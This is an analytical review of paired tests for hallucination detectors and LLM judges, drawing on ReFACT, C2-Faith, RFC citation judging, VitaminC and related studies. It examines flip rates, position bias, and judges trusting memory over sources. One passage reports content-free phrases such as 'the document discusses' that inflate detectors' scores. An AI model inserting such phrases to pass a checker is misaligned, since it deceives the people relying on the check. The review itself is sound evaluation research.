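The paper's main result is that comparing two answers is "paradoxically harder" than judging one, with GPT-4o's F1 falling from 0.67 to 0.53, but the two F1 scores measure different things. In the single-answer test, F1 measures how well a model finds the corrupted answers. Under that definition, F1 in the paired test would equal accuracy, because each pair has exactly one corrupted answer and the model picks exactly one. Every wrong choice would be both a miss and a false alarm, so precision, sensitivity and F1 would all be the same. GPT-4o's accuracy in the paired test was 0.60, so its F1 of 0.53 must measure something else.

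The detailed figures are consistent with averaging two scores, such as one F1 for choosing the answer shown first and another for choosing the answer shown second. For five of the smaller models, the average also seems to include an empty third category, which would lower it by a third. Gemma-3-12B, for example, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.48, which is two thirds of 0.72 and therefore roughly two thirds of its accuracy of 0.71. Its F1 appears to drop from 0.63 to 0.48 even though its accuracy rises from 65% to 71%.

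The accuracies are comparable, because accuracy on single answers is the minimum derived above. Six of the nine models fell below that minimum and three rose above it. With 1,001 pairs, differences of less than about four percentage points could be luck, and the differences for the two smallest models and GPT-4o-mini are that small. Llama-3.3-70B lost its whole advantage over chance, and GPT-4o lost seven points. The paradox therefore holds for several models, but it is smaller than it appears from the F1 scores, and Gemma-3-12B is a clear exception.

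A preference for one position may explain part of the fall. If the averages work as described and each position held the correct answer half the time, a model that chose the same position in nearly nine pairs out of ten would get GPT-4o's precision of 0.73, recall of 0.59 and F1 of 0.53. For Llama-3.3-70B it would be more than nine in ten, while Gemma-3-12B's figures show little or no such preference. This kind of preference recreates the threshold problem, because the model chooses the answer in the other position only if it looks much better. But Gemma-3-27B had the second-largest fall, 15 points, with only a mild preference, so position can't explain all of it. Testing every pair in both orders would show how much position matters, since a model that picks the first answer both times has contradicted itself.

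Wang and colleagues also told the models that an answer was wrong and asked them to locate the error. They counted a reply as correct if the overlap between the passage it named and the altered passage made up at least half of their combined text. GPT-4o found 66% of the negated sentences and 47% of the replaced terms, and Llama-3.3-70B found 69% and 13%. Among 5,826 wrong replies from the seven Gemma-3 and Llama models, 61% pointed to something unrelated to the error, often a generic scientific phrase, and 91% did not overlap the altered words at all. A model that correctly flags an answer in ReFACT may therefore be relying on the wrong sentence.

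The paper calls this pattern "scale-invariant", but its breakdown only partly supports this. Between the smallest and largest models, the share of wrong replies that were unrelated fell from about 64% to 61% in the Llama family and from 67% to 52% in the Gemma-3 family. These are percentages of wrong replies only, and the larger Gemma models gave fewer wrong replies.

All nine models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the Gemma-3 models in March 2025. The benchmark's repository lists results only for models from the original study, and nobody seems to have published a ReFACT result for a current model, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how well today's models judge. The arithmetic linking the two tests applies to any model, and any judge still needs to be checked for a preference for one answer position.

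### Answers with more and more errors

Gharsallah and colleagues (2025) made a series of five answers to each question, with four unsound versions instead of the single one in a pair. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. The first answer, A0, paraphrases the reference answer. A program then marks its factual details, leaves out any that share words with the question, and has a language model rank the rest by importance. The top-ranked details, about 80% of them, go into four groups that each mix more and less important ones. A model falsifies one group to make A1, a second group as well to make A2, and so on up to A4, where only about a fifth of the details remain true.

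Gharsallah and colleagues then measured the correlation between each method's factuality score and the error level. Scores should fall as errors accumulate, so the best possible correlation is −1. Six language models served as judges and gave scores from 1 to 5. Another method, the "factual correctness" measure from the RAGAS toolkit, splits the answer and the reference into single claims and checks how many match. The researchers also built a cheaper variant that uses an entailment classifier for the checking. Every method had access to the reference answer.

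| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma-3-4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge | Phi-4-14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Prometheus-v2-7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Judge | Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Entailment variant | Gemma-3-12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
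| Entailment variant | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight line, while Kendall's depends only on their order. Five levels make ten pairs of answers, so one swap between neighbouring levels lowers a perfect Kendall correlation from 1 to 0.8 in absolute value. Kendall's correlation is stronger than Pearson's in every row, which would be unusual if both were calculated over all 500 answers together. The researchers may have calculated Kendall's within each question and averaged the results, though they don't specify this in their paper. If so, differences between questions would weaken only Pearson's correlation, much as they lower AUROC but not the within-pair ranking rate.

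The results in Gharsallah and colleagues' paper support the claim that the claim-by-claim methods track the number of factual errors better than the judges do, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that they detect errors better. A detector that passed every A0 answer and flagged every answer from A1 to A4 would make no mistakes, but the Pearson correlation of its verdicts with the level would be only −0.71, weaker than that of two of the judges. The test also suits RAGAS unusually well. The levels rise with the share of falsified details, and RAGAS measures the share of claims that match, so its average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of details still true. A judge following the written instructions, by contrast, could reasonably give a 2, for "multiple factual inaccuracies", to several levels in a row.

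In a small human check, an expert wrote answers at the same five levels for 20 of the questions, and two evaluators compared them with the program's answers without knowing which were which. They compared 80 pairs, leaving out A0. Both evaluators found both answers suitable for the level in 32 pairs, and they preferred opposite sides in only two. But their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.11, barely above chance. The check makes it plausible that the program's edits are about as good as an expert's, but it can't show that the steps between levels are equal or that every edit is false. In one series, for example, "264 times" becomes "approximately 264 times", which doesn't make the answer false.

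A graded series is most useful when a detector gives both answers in a pair the same verdict. Suppose two detectors, each with a threshold of 0.5, produce these scores on one series.

| | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual detector | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Stuck detector | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both detectors rank A0 and A1 correctly, and neither changes its verdict between them. They differ on the rest of the series, where the gradual detector flags an answer once enough of it is false and the stuck one never does. Both miss A1, which is already unsound. A threshold of 0.15 would make both flag it, and would be suitable provided that sound answers to other questions also score below 0.15.

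A series can also reveal scores that move in the wrong direction as errors are added. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a 2021 forerunner, GO FIGURE, which inserted growing numbers of errors into summaries and found that two common measures of word overlap sometimes rated the more corrupted summary higher. But because each level keeps the errors of the one before, a change of verdict at A3 could be due to the newest errors or to the accumulated total. Separating the two requires further versions that contain only the A3 edits.

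## What paired tests have found about detectors

Few published tests of hallucination detectors report all four outcomes for their pairs. Some report average changes in score, and others report sensitivity and specificity but no flip rate. Many of these results can still be compared using the formulas above, as long as it is clear what each test measured.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace measured how much six detectors' scores changed when humans corrected GenAudit's faulty summaries and when GPT-4 made harmless rewrites of the same summaries. They also tested adding random sentences copied from the source to the end of summaries. All six detectors give higher scores to more factual summaries, the reverse of a hallucination score, so a good detector should raise its score for the correction and barely change it for the other edits.

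Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score each summary, responded consistently to corrections. QuestEval, which is based on question answering, and SummaC, which uses an entailment classifier, hardly responded to them. When the researchers appended a random source sentence, the scores from SummaC and three specialised classifiers (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) rose sharply, often by at least as much as after a real correction. UniEval and MiniCheck also tended to give lower scores to rewrites that added negations without changing the meaning.

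Unlike the rewrites, the appended sentences can properly change a detector's score. If the source supports two of a summary's three statements, adding a supported fourth raises the supported share from 67% to 75%, so a score that measures this share should rise. The verdict on the whole summary should stay the same, because the error is still there.

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for phrases that raise scores without adding content. They searched high-scoring summaries for common word pairs, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". A second phrase asserted that the summary agreed with the document. Adding such a phrase to the end of a summary raised the scores of SummaC and the three specialised classifiers by about 0.10 to 0.15, similar to the usual gain from a correction. When the phrase replaced the whole summary, these detectors scored it more than 0.2 higher than the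 original. The second result is weaker evidence against the detectors, because a phrase with almost no content makes almost no claims that could be wrong.

In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. In another, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, only AlignScore's verdict would change from flag to pass, even though MiniCheck's score rose more.

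The average change in score does not determine the flip rate. An average rise of 0.15 could mean that every score rose by 0.15 without changing any verdict, or that 15% of the scores went from 0 to 1, changing the verdict each time.

### The same two claims with their labels reversed

GPT-4o-mini did best in these tests, but its scores might have been based partly on memory. To find out, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a collection of claims from Wikipedia. Each claim comes with a false counterpart and a version of the article rewritten to support the false claim. GPT-4o-mini scored both claims against the original article and against the rewritten one.

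| Source | True claim | False claim | Unsound claim scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | sound | unsound | 0.2% of pairs |
| Rewritten article | unsound | sound | 3.1% of pairs |

The within-pair ranking rate was therefore at most 99.8% with the original articles and 96.9% with the rewritten ones. Any ties would lower both figures. The average gap between the two answers' scores was also smaller when the article contradicted what the model had probably learned in training.

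Memory clearly had some effect. But a judge that relied on memory alone would have misordered every pair with a rewritten article, and GPT-4o-mini misordered about 3% of them. The paper's conclusion that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge is too strong for this result.

All six detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so the failures of UniEval or SummaC are now mostly of historical interest. SummEdits, the collection of edited summaries that Laban and colleagues published in 2023, is still in use. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes it among six hallucination datasets in a much wider test of Jev, a decision model. On 31 benchmarks, covering failures from flattery to power seeking, Jev reached a median AUROC of 0.886 with one generic yes-or-no question. Questions tailored to each benchmark added only about 0.006. The median is weak evidence of how Jev performs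 on SummEdits, and AUROC does not use the dataset's most useful feature, the several sound and unsound edits of each checked summary. A tester with the individual verdicts could calculate both flip rates and unwarranted flip rates.

### One wrong step in a correct solution

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) edited chains of reasoning instead of summaries. They used 450 model-written solutions to maths problems, each with at least five steps, in which people had marked every step correct. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before. The standard is therefore whether a step follows from the earlier ones, rather than whether it agrees with a source or the facts. For example, changing "5! = 120" to "4! = 24" leaves a true statement, but it is a wrong step in a solution that needs 5!.

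Three judges took two tests. In the first, they saw the earlier steps and the next step, either original or altered, and decided whether it followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and named the first wrong step or said there was none. Each judge saw both versions of every solution, so the researchers could have counted the flips, but the paper gives only the detection and false alarm rates. The last three columns are calculated from those rates.

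| Judge and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Correct flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one step | 82.7% | 88.6% | 0.71 | 71–83% | 71–94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, one step | 94.7% | 70.4% | 0.65 | 65–70% | 65–76% |
| o4-mini, one step | 92.0% | 89.6% | 0.82 | 82–90% | 82–98% |
| GPT-4.1, whole solution | 89.3% | 45.1% | 0.34 | 34–45% | 34–56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, whole solution | 88.4% | 50.7% | 0.39 | 39–51% | 39–62% |
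| o4-mini, whole solution | 94.2% | 59.6% | 0.54 | 54–60% | 54–65% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps in the first test, but it also flagged 30% of the correct ones and had the lowest J of the three judges. In the second test, all three caught about nine in ten altered solutions but flagged between 40% and 55% of the correct ones, far more than in the first test.

A judge has more chances to raise a false alarm when it checks a whole solution. The typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini had wrongly flagged each step independently at the 10.4% rate from the first test, it would have flagged 76% of the correct solutions. It actually flagged 40%, so reading the whole solution may have prevented some mistakes. Still, a long correct answer is much more likely to be flagged than a single correct step.

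o4-mini identified the exact altered step in 68.0% of the altered solutions but passed only 59.6% of the originals. So in at least 8.4% of the pairs, it found the altered step but also flagged the original solution, and its verdict stayed the same even though it had responded to the edit. In ReFACT, many models instead flagged an altered answer but pointed to the wrong passage.

Mittal and Arike also tested omissions by deleting between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asking the judges for a completeness score from 0 to 4. As the deletions grew, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 3.82 to 2.95 and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 3.90 to 3.29. The reference scores fell further, from 3.47 to 2.17. GPT-4.1 produced these too, but it was shown the deleted steps, so they are a rough guide to how complete each solution was. The judges lowered their scores when steps were missing, but still scored solutions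 with large gaps fairly high.

### Small and large errors of fact

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied how far an altered fact lies from the truth. Its text benchmark, HaluText, uses Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, in English and Chinese. Language models altered names, numbers and other details to make "obvious", "moderate" or "subtle" errors. In the main test, 14 models judged the texts without a source document, relying on what they had learned in training. An answer of "uncertain" counted as half right.

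Average sensitivity was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. The three groups differ in how many facts they change as well as in how far the errors are from the truth, which may be why the subtle errors were not the hardest to catch. In the published examples, an "obvious" passage about a music duo has three wrong details. A "subtle" one about a popular song has five small changes, including a year and a catalogue number that are each off by one, plus an invented reference to *Variety* magazine.

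A detector only has to find one of these errors to flag the passage correctly. If it had a 25% chance of finding each of six errors independently, it would catch 82% of such passages. The results for HaluText therefore can't show how sensitivity depends on the size of an error. Measuring this would require records in which one fact changes by different amounts, such as 212 ferry passengers becoming 213, 250 or 2.

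The full benchmark contains a sound and an unsound version of each record, but the researchers made sure their test set never included both, so the flip rate can only be roughly estimated. Average accuracy on these texts was about 65%, and average sensitivity was about 82%. If half the test texts were sound, as the description of a balanced set suggests, average specificity was only about 48%. J would then be about 0.30, and an average model would flip correctly on between 30% and 48% of pairs. In these figures, each "uncertain" counts as half a flag.

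Accuracy varied widely between the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% in Chinese and 85% in English, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%.

### Outdated citations and their replacements

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) comes closest to a complete paired test of recent models. It uses RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. A newer RFC sometimes replaces an older one, and the publisher's index records every replacement, so the labels need no annotators.

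Each of Shah and colleagues' 48 records contains a question about which document specifies a certain subject on a given date. The unsound answer cites an RFC that another RFC had replaced by that date, and the sound answer cites the replacement. Judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. They listed the problems they found and gave a reason for each. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

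The next table gives the results under this rule and under a looser one, where any objection counts as a flag. The correct flips are calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Unsound answers caught | Sound answers called outdated or not yet published | Correct flips | Unsound answers with any objection | Sound answers with any objection | Correct flips, any objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
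| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 1 | 45–46 | 46 | 10 | 36–38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 43 | 43 | 22 | 21–26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 19 | 19–29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 19 | 12–29 |

All the figures are out of 48. Under the strict rule, three judges raised no false alarms on the sound answers. Whenever they caught a flawed answer, they had therefore passed its sound partner, so the full paired table can be worked out from the catch and false-alarm rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, flagged only the flawed answer in 90% of the pairs and never flagged only the sound one.

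Under the looser rule, Gemini's rate of correct flips falls to between 44% and 54%, because it flagged 22 of the sound answers for other reasons. Shah and colleagues suspect that their question caused many of these flags, because it uses the old document's title and a correct answer can therefore seem to name the wrong document. They didn't test this. A developer who holds back every flagged answer would get the looser rule's results whatever caused the flags.

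Another comparison keeps the answer the same but changes the date in the question to one before the replacement, so the citation is correct. The four judges in the table passed nearly all of these answers. In a pilot study, an older open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, almost as many as Gemini. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers whose citation was still valid on the date given in the question. Its J was about −0.02, and it judged both versions correctly in at most five of the 48 pairs.

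Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a record of which documents were still in force. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers next removed half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge still caught under each wording of the record.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
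|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the plain "in force" line, none of the judges called a sound answer outdated, so the first two columns are directly comparable with the strict rule's correct flips. Gemini's correct flips fell from about 96% of pairs to 4%, although it still had both documents. Catches were almost as low with the line "no replacement recorded", which was true.

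A second random choice of missing replacements gave similar results. Over the 36 distinct replacements in the two samples, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini (95% interval 67 to 92), 61 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. Random variation is unlikely to explain these drops, because when the researchers accidentally repeated a block of 72 prompts in the pilot, 30 replies changed but only one catch did.

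These results come from one collection of technical documents, and the two answers in a pair differ by more than one word, since the document's number, date and sometimes title change. They still show that a paired result depends on both the judge and the material it receives, so a developer who adds a database to the prompt needs to run the test again.

### Which edits change the verdict

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of edits, from their tests of seven judges of scientific claims. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed in either direction after each kind of edit.

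| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| **Unsound changes** | |
| Strengthening a word of quantity | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| **Sound changes** | |
| Reordering the clauses | 8.4% |
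| Changing the register | 5.3% |
| Changing the layout | 2.9% |

Removing a hedge, the same kind of edit as changing "may have caused" to "caused" in the ferry answer, changed about one verdict in five. Using a stronger word of quantity changed more than twice as many. Chen and colleagues group the edits into those that widen what a claim covers, which changed 38.3% of verdicts on average, and those that state it more firmly, which changed 26.2%. The first group changed more verdicts for all seven judges, though the difference was almost zero for Llama 4 Scout. However, removing a condition, which belongs to the second group, changed more verdicts than two of the four edits in the first.

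In Mittal and Arike's first test, o4-mini caught 93% of the steps with a changed number and 95% of those with a changed mathematical operator, but 81% (30 of 37) of those that the editing model had moderately rewritten. The steps it missed also contained fewer mathematical symbols and more ordinary language than the steps it caught. Mittal and Arike don't give false alarm rates by type of edit, so o4-mini may have been worse at telling correct wordy steps from incorrect ones, or it may have flagged all wordy steps less often.

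Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast between easy and hard errors. When the old and new documents had nearly the same title, each judge caught at least 29 of the 33 outdated citations. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught the most, 13 of 15, and Gemma 4 the fewest, 2 of 15. The records with nearly matching titles usually had very similar abstracts too, so the titles may not be what helped the judges.

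The difference between Chen and colleagues' 21% and Mittal and Arike's 93% can't be attributed to the edit alone, because the studies used different judges and tasks. Chen and colleagues also chose thresholds that kept verdicts stable under sound changes, while Mittal and Arike took each judge's answer. Within each study, detectors did better on definite wrong numbers or symbols, or clear changes in what a claim covered, than on slightly overconfident wording or errors in ordinary prose. That is a problem for summaries of research or news, where "may have caused" and "caused" can lead a reader to different decisions.

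### Larger and newer models

Size helps most clearly within families of open models. On HaluText, Qwen3-8B was right on about 53% of the Chinese texts and 54% of the English ones, barely better than guessing. The largest Qwen3 model was right on 63% and 62%. Llama models improved similarly between 8 and 70 billion parameters. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse than the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Chinese and only about one point better in English. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 Mini by six points in English and did no better in Chinese.

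These accuracies depend partly on how often a model answers "uncertain", because that answer earns half a point. GPT-5 Mini gave it for 43% of the Chinese texts and 56% of the English ones.

Newer models aren't necessarily better detectors either. HY3-Preview, a 2026 model from Tencent, scored about 62% in both languages, close to the much older Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than 20 points higher than both.

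Comparing model generations across studies is harder because no two of these studies used the same records. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have done well on outdated citations because they are better judges or because the errors were easier to detect. Shah and colleagues' comparison of Gemini with Qwen 2.5 32B is more useful because both models judged citations from the same collection. Qwen, the older model, failed almost completely when the date in the question changed.

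The evidence also ages quickly. Ramprasad and Wallace tested only detectors that are now at least two years old. C2-Faith tested models from 2025, as did parts of the other studies. The newest judges in these experiments include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. None is from the same generation as GPT-6 Sol, which Liu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth without pairs. The high false alarm rates in C2-Faith and the missed hedges in Chen and colleagues' study are worth testing for in the newest models, but may no longer occur.

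### Catching more errors and raising more false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but a detector that catches more errors than another doesn't necessarily raise more false alarms. In C2-Faith's first test, the judge that caught the most errors also raised the most false alarms. In the second test, o4-mini caught the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms.

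Shah and colleagues included a harder kind of sound answer, which cites an RFC that a newer RFC has updated but not replaced. With no record to consult, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these 48 answers and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9, although GPT-5.5 caught nine more of the real errors. Gemini and Gemma each flagged 6, but Gemini caught 12 more errors than Gemma. Some of the false alarms are debatable, since a few of the updates introduce a new version of a protocol and a reader might reasonably prefer to cite the newer RFC.

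Changing a single judge's prompt often moved catches and false alarms together. With the "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini raised no false alarms on these harder answers. The warning that the record was incomplete restored nearly all of their lost catches, but it also brought back 8 false alarms for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Gemini, as many as with no record. A test that counted only catches would have hidden the added false alarms.

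Changing the prompt can sometimes reduce a judge's false alarms without causing it to miss more errors. When the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt for Qwen 2.5 32B, one of them a correct answer that the judge should pass, its false alarms on citations that were valid at the time fell from 43 to 5. It still caught about as many outdated citations, and its J rose from −0.02 to 0.79. Much of the model's poor result in the pilot therefore came from the prompt.

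## Why a detector may fail to change its verdict

Suppose a detector passes the answer that says doctors treated three ferry passengers, and also passes the version that says five. It is tempting to conclude that the detector never compared either answer with the news report. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The edit made a sound answer unsound.
2. The detector noticed the edit.
3. A detector that checks answers against the source and notices such an edit will change its verdict.
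4. The verdict did not change.

An unchanged verdict in a paired test does not by itself establish that the detector fails to check answers against the source. The label may be wrong, or the detector may have failed to register the edit. Other possible reasons include that what the detector learned in training outweighed the source, that it flagged the base answer for a reason unrelated to the edit, or that its score moved without crossing the threshold.

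### Telling the explanations apart

A tester should check the label first, because the other checks assume it is right. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) edited the numbers in true claims to make the claims false. One of its six edits replaces the number with # symbols. GPT-5.4 Pro called only 17% of these masked claims false, compared with 86 to 93% for four of the other five edits. The paper counts the other verdicts on masked claims as errors, but a claim with its number hidden doesn't state a wrong number, so many of the unchanged verdicts are defensible. Leaving out the masked claims would raise the model's average from 74% to about 87%. People who don't know the intended label can find such cases by judging each version against the source.

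To find out whether a judge noticed an edit, a tester can ask it for the number of treated passengers in each answer. A correct reply shows only that the judge can find the number when asked, which is easier than spotting it unprompted. A more direct test, which also works for classifiers that can't answer questions, is to give the detector the edited sentence alone with the same source. If the detector flags "Doctors treated five passengers for smoke inhalation" but passes the full answer, the surrounding text kept it from detecting the error.

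If the detector flags both versions, the tester needs to know why it flagged the base answer. A judge can report the error it found in each version. If it reports a missing detail in the base answer and an error in the number of passengers in the unsound variant, it responded to the edit even though its verdict stayed the same.

Detectors often flag missing details as errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to list every unsupported statement in a summary. The models often listed details that the summary had left out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary said. The tester should compare the error reported by the detector with the edited words, because many models in the ReFACT tests flagged an altered answer but pointed to the wrong passage.

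A detector's scores can show an effect too small to change its verdict. If a judge gives only verdicts, the tester can run it many times on each version and compare how often it flags each one. In both cases, an edit of about the same size that introduces no error should have a smaller effect.

### True statements that the source does not contain

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also took 150 missed errors from each model and sorted them by type. For all four models, the largest group was statements that were true but absent from the source. In one example, the document mentions an asteroid without naming it, and the summary correctly calls it Ryugu.

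The models may have missed these errors because the statements matched what they had learned in training. To test this, annotators replaced the true detail with a similar but false one, such as London with another British city. The source supports neither version, so a detector that relies only on the source should treat them alike. But the models detected 88.1% of the false replacements after missing all of the originals.

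That comparison is slightly unfair, because Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with errors that the models had already missed once. The models would have caught some of them by chance on a second attempt, even without a replacement. Running the unchanged summaries again would show how many, but chance would have to play a very large role to explain a rise to 88%.

In the ferry record, the matching edit adds the true detail "Norway's second-largest city" after "Bergen". A detector that passes this edit may have processed the report correctly but then applied the factual standard, which the added detail meets. An invented detail about an invented town would rule out this explanation, because the detector could have no prior information about it. The four models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so newer ones may make this mistake less often.

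### Editing the source instead of the answer

A tester can also leave the answer alone and change the source. If the ferry report is changed to say that doctors treated five passengers, the answer that says three becomes unsound. Pairing each version of the answer with each version of the report gives four cases.

| | Report says three | Report says five |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer says three** | sound | unsound |
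| **Answer says five** | unsound | sound |

The paired tests described so far mostly compare the two answers in one column. Tests that edit the source compare the two cases in one row, which share the same answer. A detector that looks only at the answer must give both cases the same verdict, so its J is exactly 0, however well it spots implausible numbers or suspicious wording. Ramprasad and Wallace used the same design, with rewritten Wikipedia articles, to test GPT-4o-mini's reliance on memory.

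*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, an early large collection of this kind built from Wikipedia's editing history. A classifier picked out about 305,000 edits that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. Where possible, other annotators then wrote two claims for each edit, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 to 5.264 million, and the two claims put sales below and above 5 million. The annotators avoided copying exact figures so that a detector couldn't succeed by matching words. They also edited sentences themselves to add 163,180 artificial cases to the 325,724 from real edits.

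Schuster and colleagues trained a small language model on FEVER, an older collection of claims about Wikipedia. When they gave it evidence that reversed the right verdict, it changed its verdict for only 56% of the claims. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. These figures count any change of verdict, and the model had three labels to choose from, so some of the new verdicts could also be wrong. But its accuracy on the real Wikipedia edits also rose from 55% to 86%, which suggests that most of the additional changes were correct.

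A detector can do well on changed answers but still do badly when the source changes instead. After Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on claims with edited numbers, it caught 98% of the new claims that an edit had made false. But on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which a number in the evidence changed, it judged both cases correctly in only 54% of pairs, down from 84% before the training. The trained model accepted a claim that the evidence refuted in 31.5% of pairs and rejected a claim that the evidence supported in 15.0%.

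A detector may also fail to change its verdict because it uses the evidence but applies a bad rule for comparing numbers, which caused many of these errors. For example, the model accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million, apparently because the two figures were close. Training on both kinds of edit solved the problem, and the model reached about 98% accuracy on each test.

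### When the judge disagrees with its reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, used all four combinations to test what happens when a judge's beliefs conflict with the material it should follow. They gave 13 language-model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer and had the judges grade the same candidates again. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

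| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates matched the reference and half did not, so GPT-4o did no better than chance once the reference was wrong. The judges' most frequent mistake was to reject a candidate that agreed with the replacement reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points even when the replacement was plausible, so the problem was not limited to random replacements, which can be absurd enough to look like clerical errors. The instructions made the reference the standard in every case.

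When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the judges could do the comparison but their beliefs interfered. Testers can check for this by asking the detector the question without a source, then seeing whether unchanged verdicts are concentrated in cases where its own answer disagrees with the edited source.

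Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help GPT-4o. On the science questions, the loss fell from 22 to 18 points with plausible replacements but rose from 49 to 66 with random ones. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may be even more inclined to rely on their own knowledge when judging, but its evidence is GPT-5.2's results in other tasks. GPT-5's small losses in the study by Lee and colleagues suggest the opposite.

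Testers can also remove a fact from the source instead of changing it. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for 39 question-answering models and found that most tended to answer even when the text no longer contained the answer. Some of these answers were right, which suggests that the models had remembered them. The same edit would test whether a detector flags an answer that has lost its support, which is harder than flagging a contradiction.

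### A limit set by how visible the edit is

Khanbayov and Kurban worked out how far unnoticed edits can distort a flip rate. Their judges see a picture, such as a bar chart, and a short piece of reasoning about it. The researchers put one false visual detail into the reasoning, for example that the tallest bar is blue. They then edit the picture to make that detail true, so a judge that rejected the reasoning should now accept it. As a control, they re-encode the picture without changing its content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two flip rates:

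VGS = flip rate under the truth-changing edit − flip rate under the control edit

VGS is an excess flip rate for edits to the source. A judge can change its verdict only if the edit changes its reading of the picture. Otherwise, it compares the same text with the same reading and reaches the same verdict. VGS therefore can't exceed the share of pictures for which the reading changes. If an edit is so faint that it changes the reading in only 30% of cases, even a judge that relies entirely on the picture can score at most 0.30. The same limit applies if the judge sees the edit but its expectations override it, so a low VGS doesn't show whether the edit was too faint or was overridden.

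Khanbayov and Kurban add a second measure to separate both from a judge that ignores pictures. The judge scores the correct and the corrupted reasoning against the unedited picture, and the error-detection rate is the share of cases in which the correct reasoning scores higher. Unlike the within-pair ranking rate, this rate counts ties as failures. If the text alone gives no clue about which reasoning is correct, a judge that can't see the picture will have an error-detection rate of at most 0.5.

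Under certain assumptions, the two measures also show how much harder the edited pictures are to read:

accuracy on original pictures − accuracy on edited pictures = error-detection rate − VGS − control flip rate

For GPT-4o on bar charts, this gives 0.58 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.23, so GPT-4o read the relevant detail correctly 23 percentage points less often after the edit.

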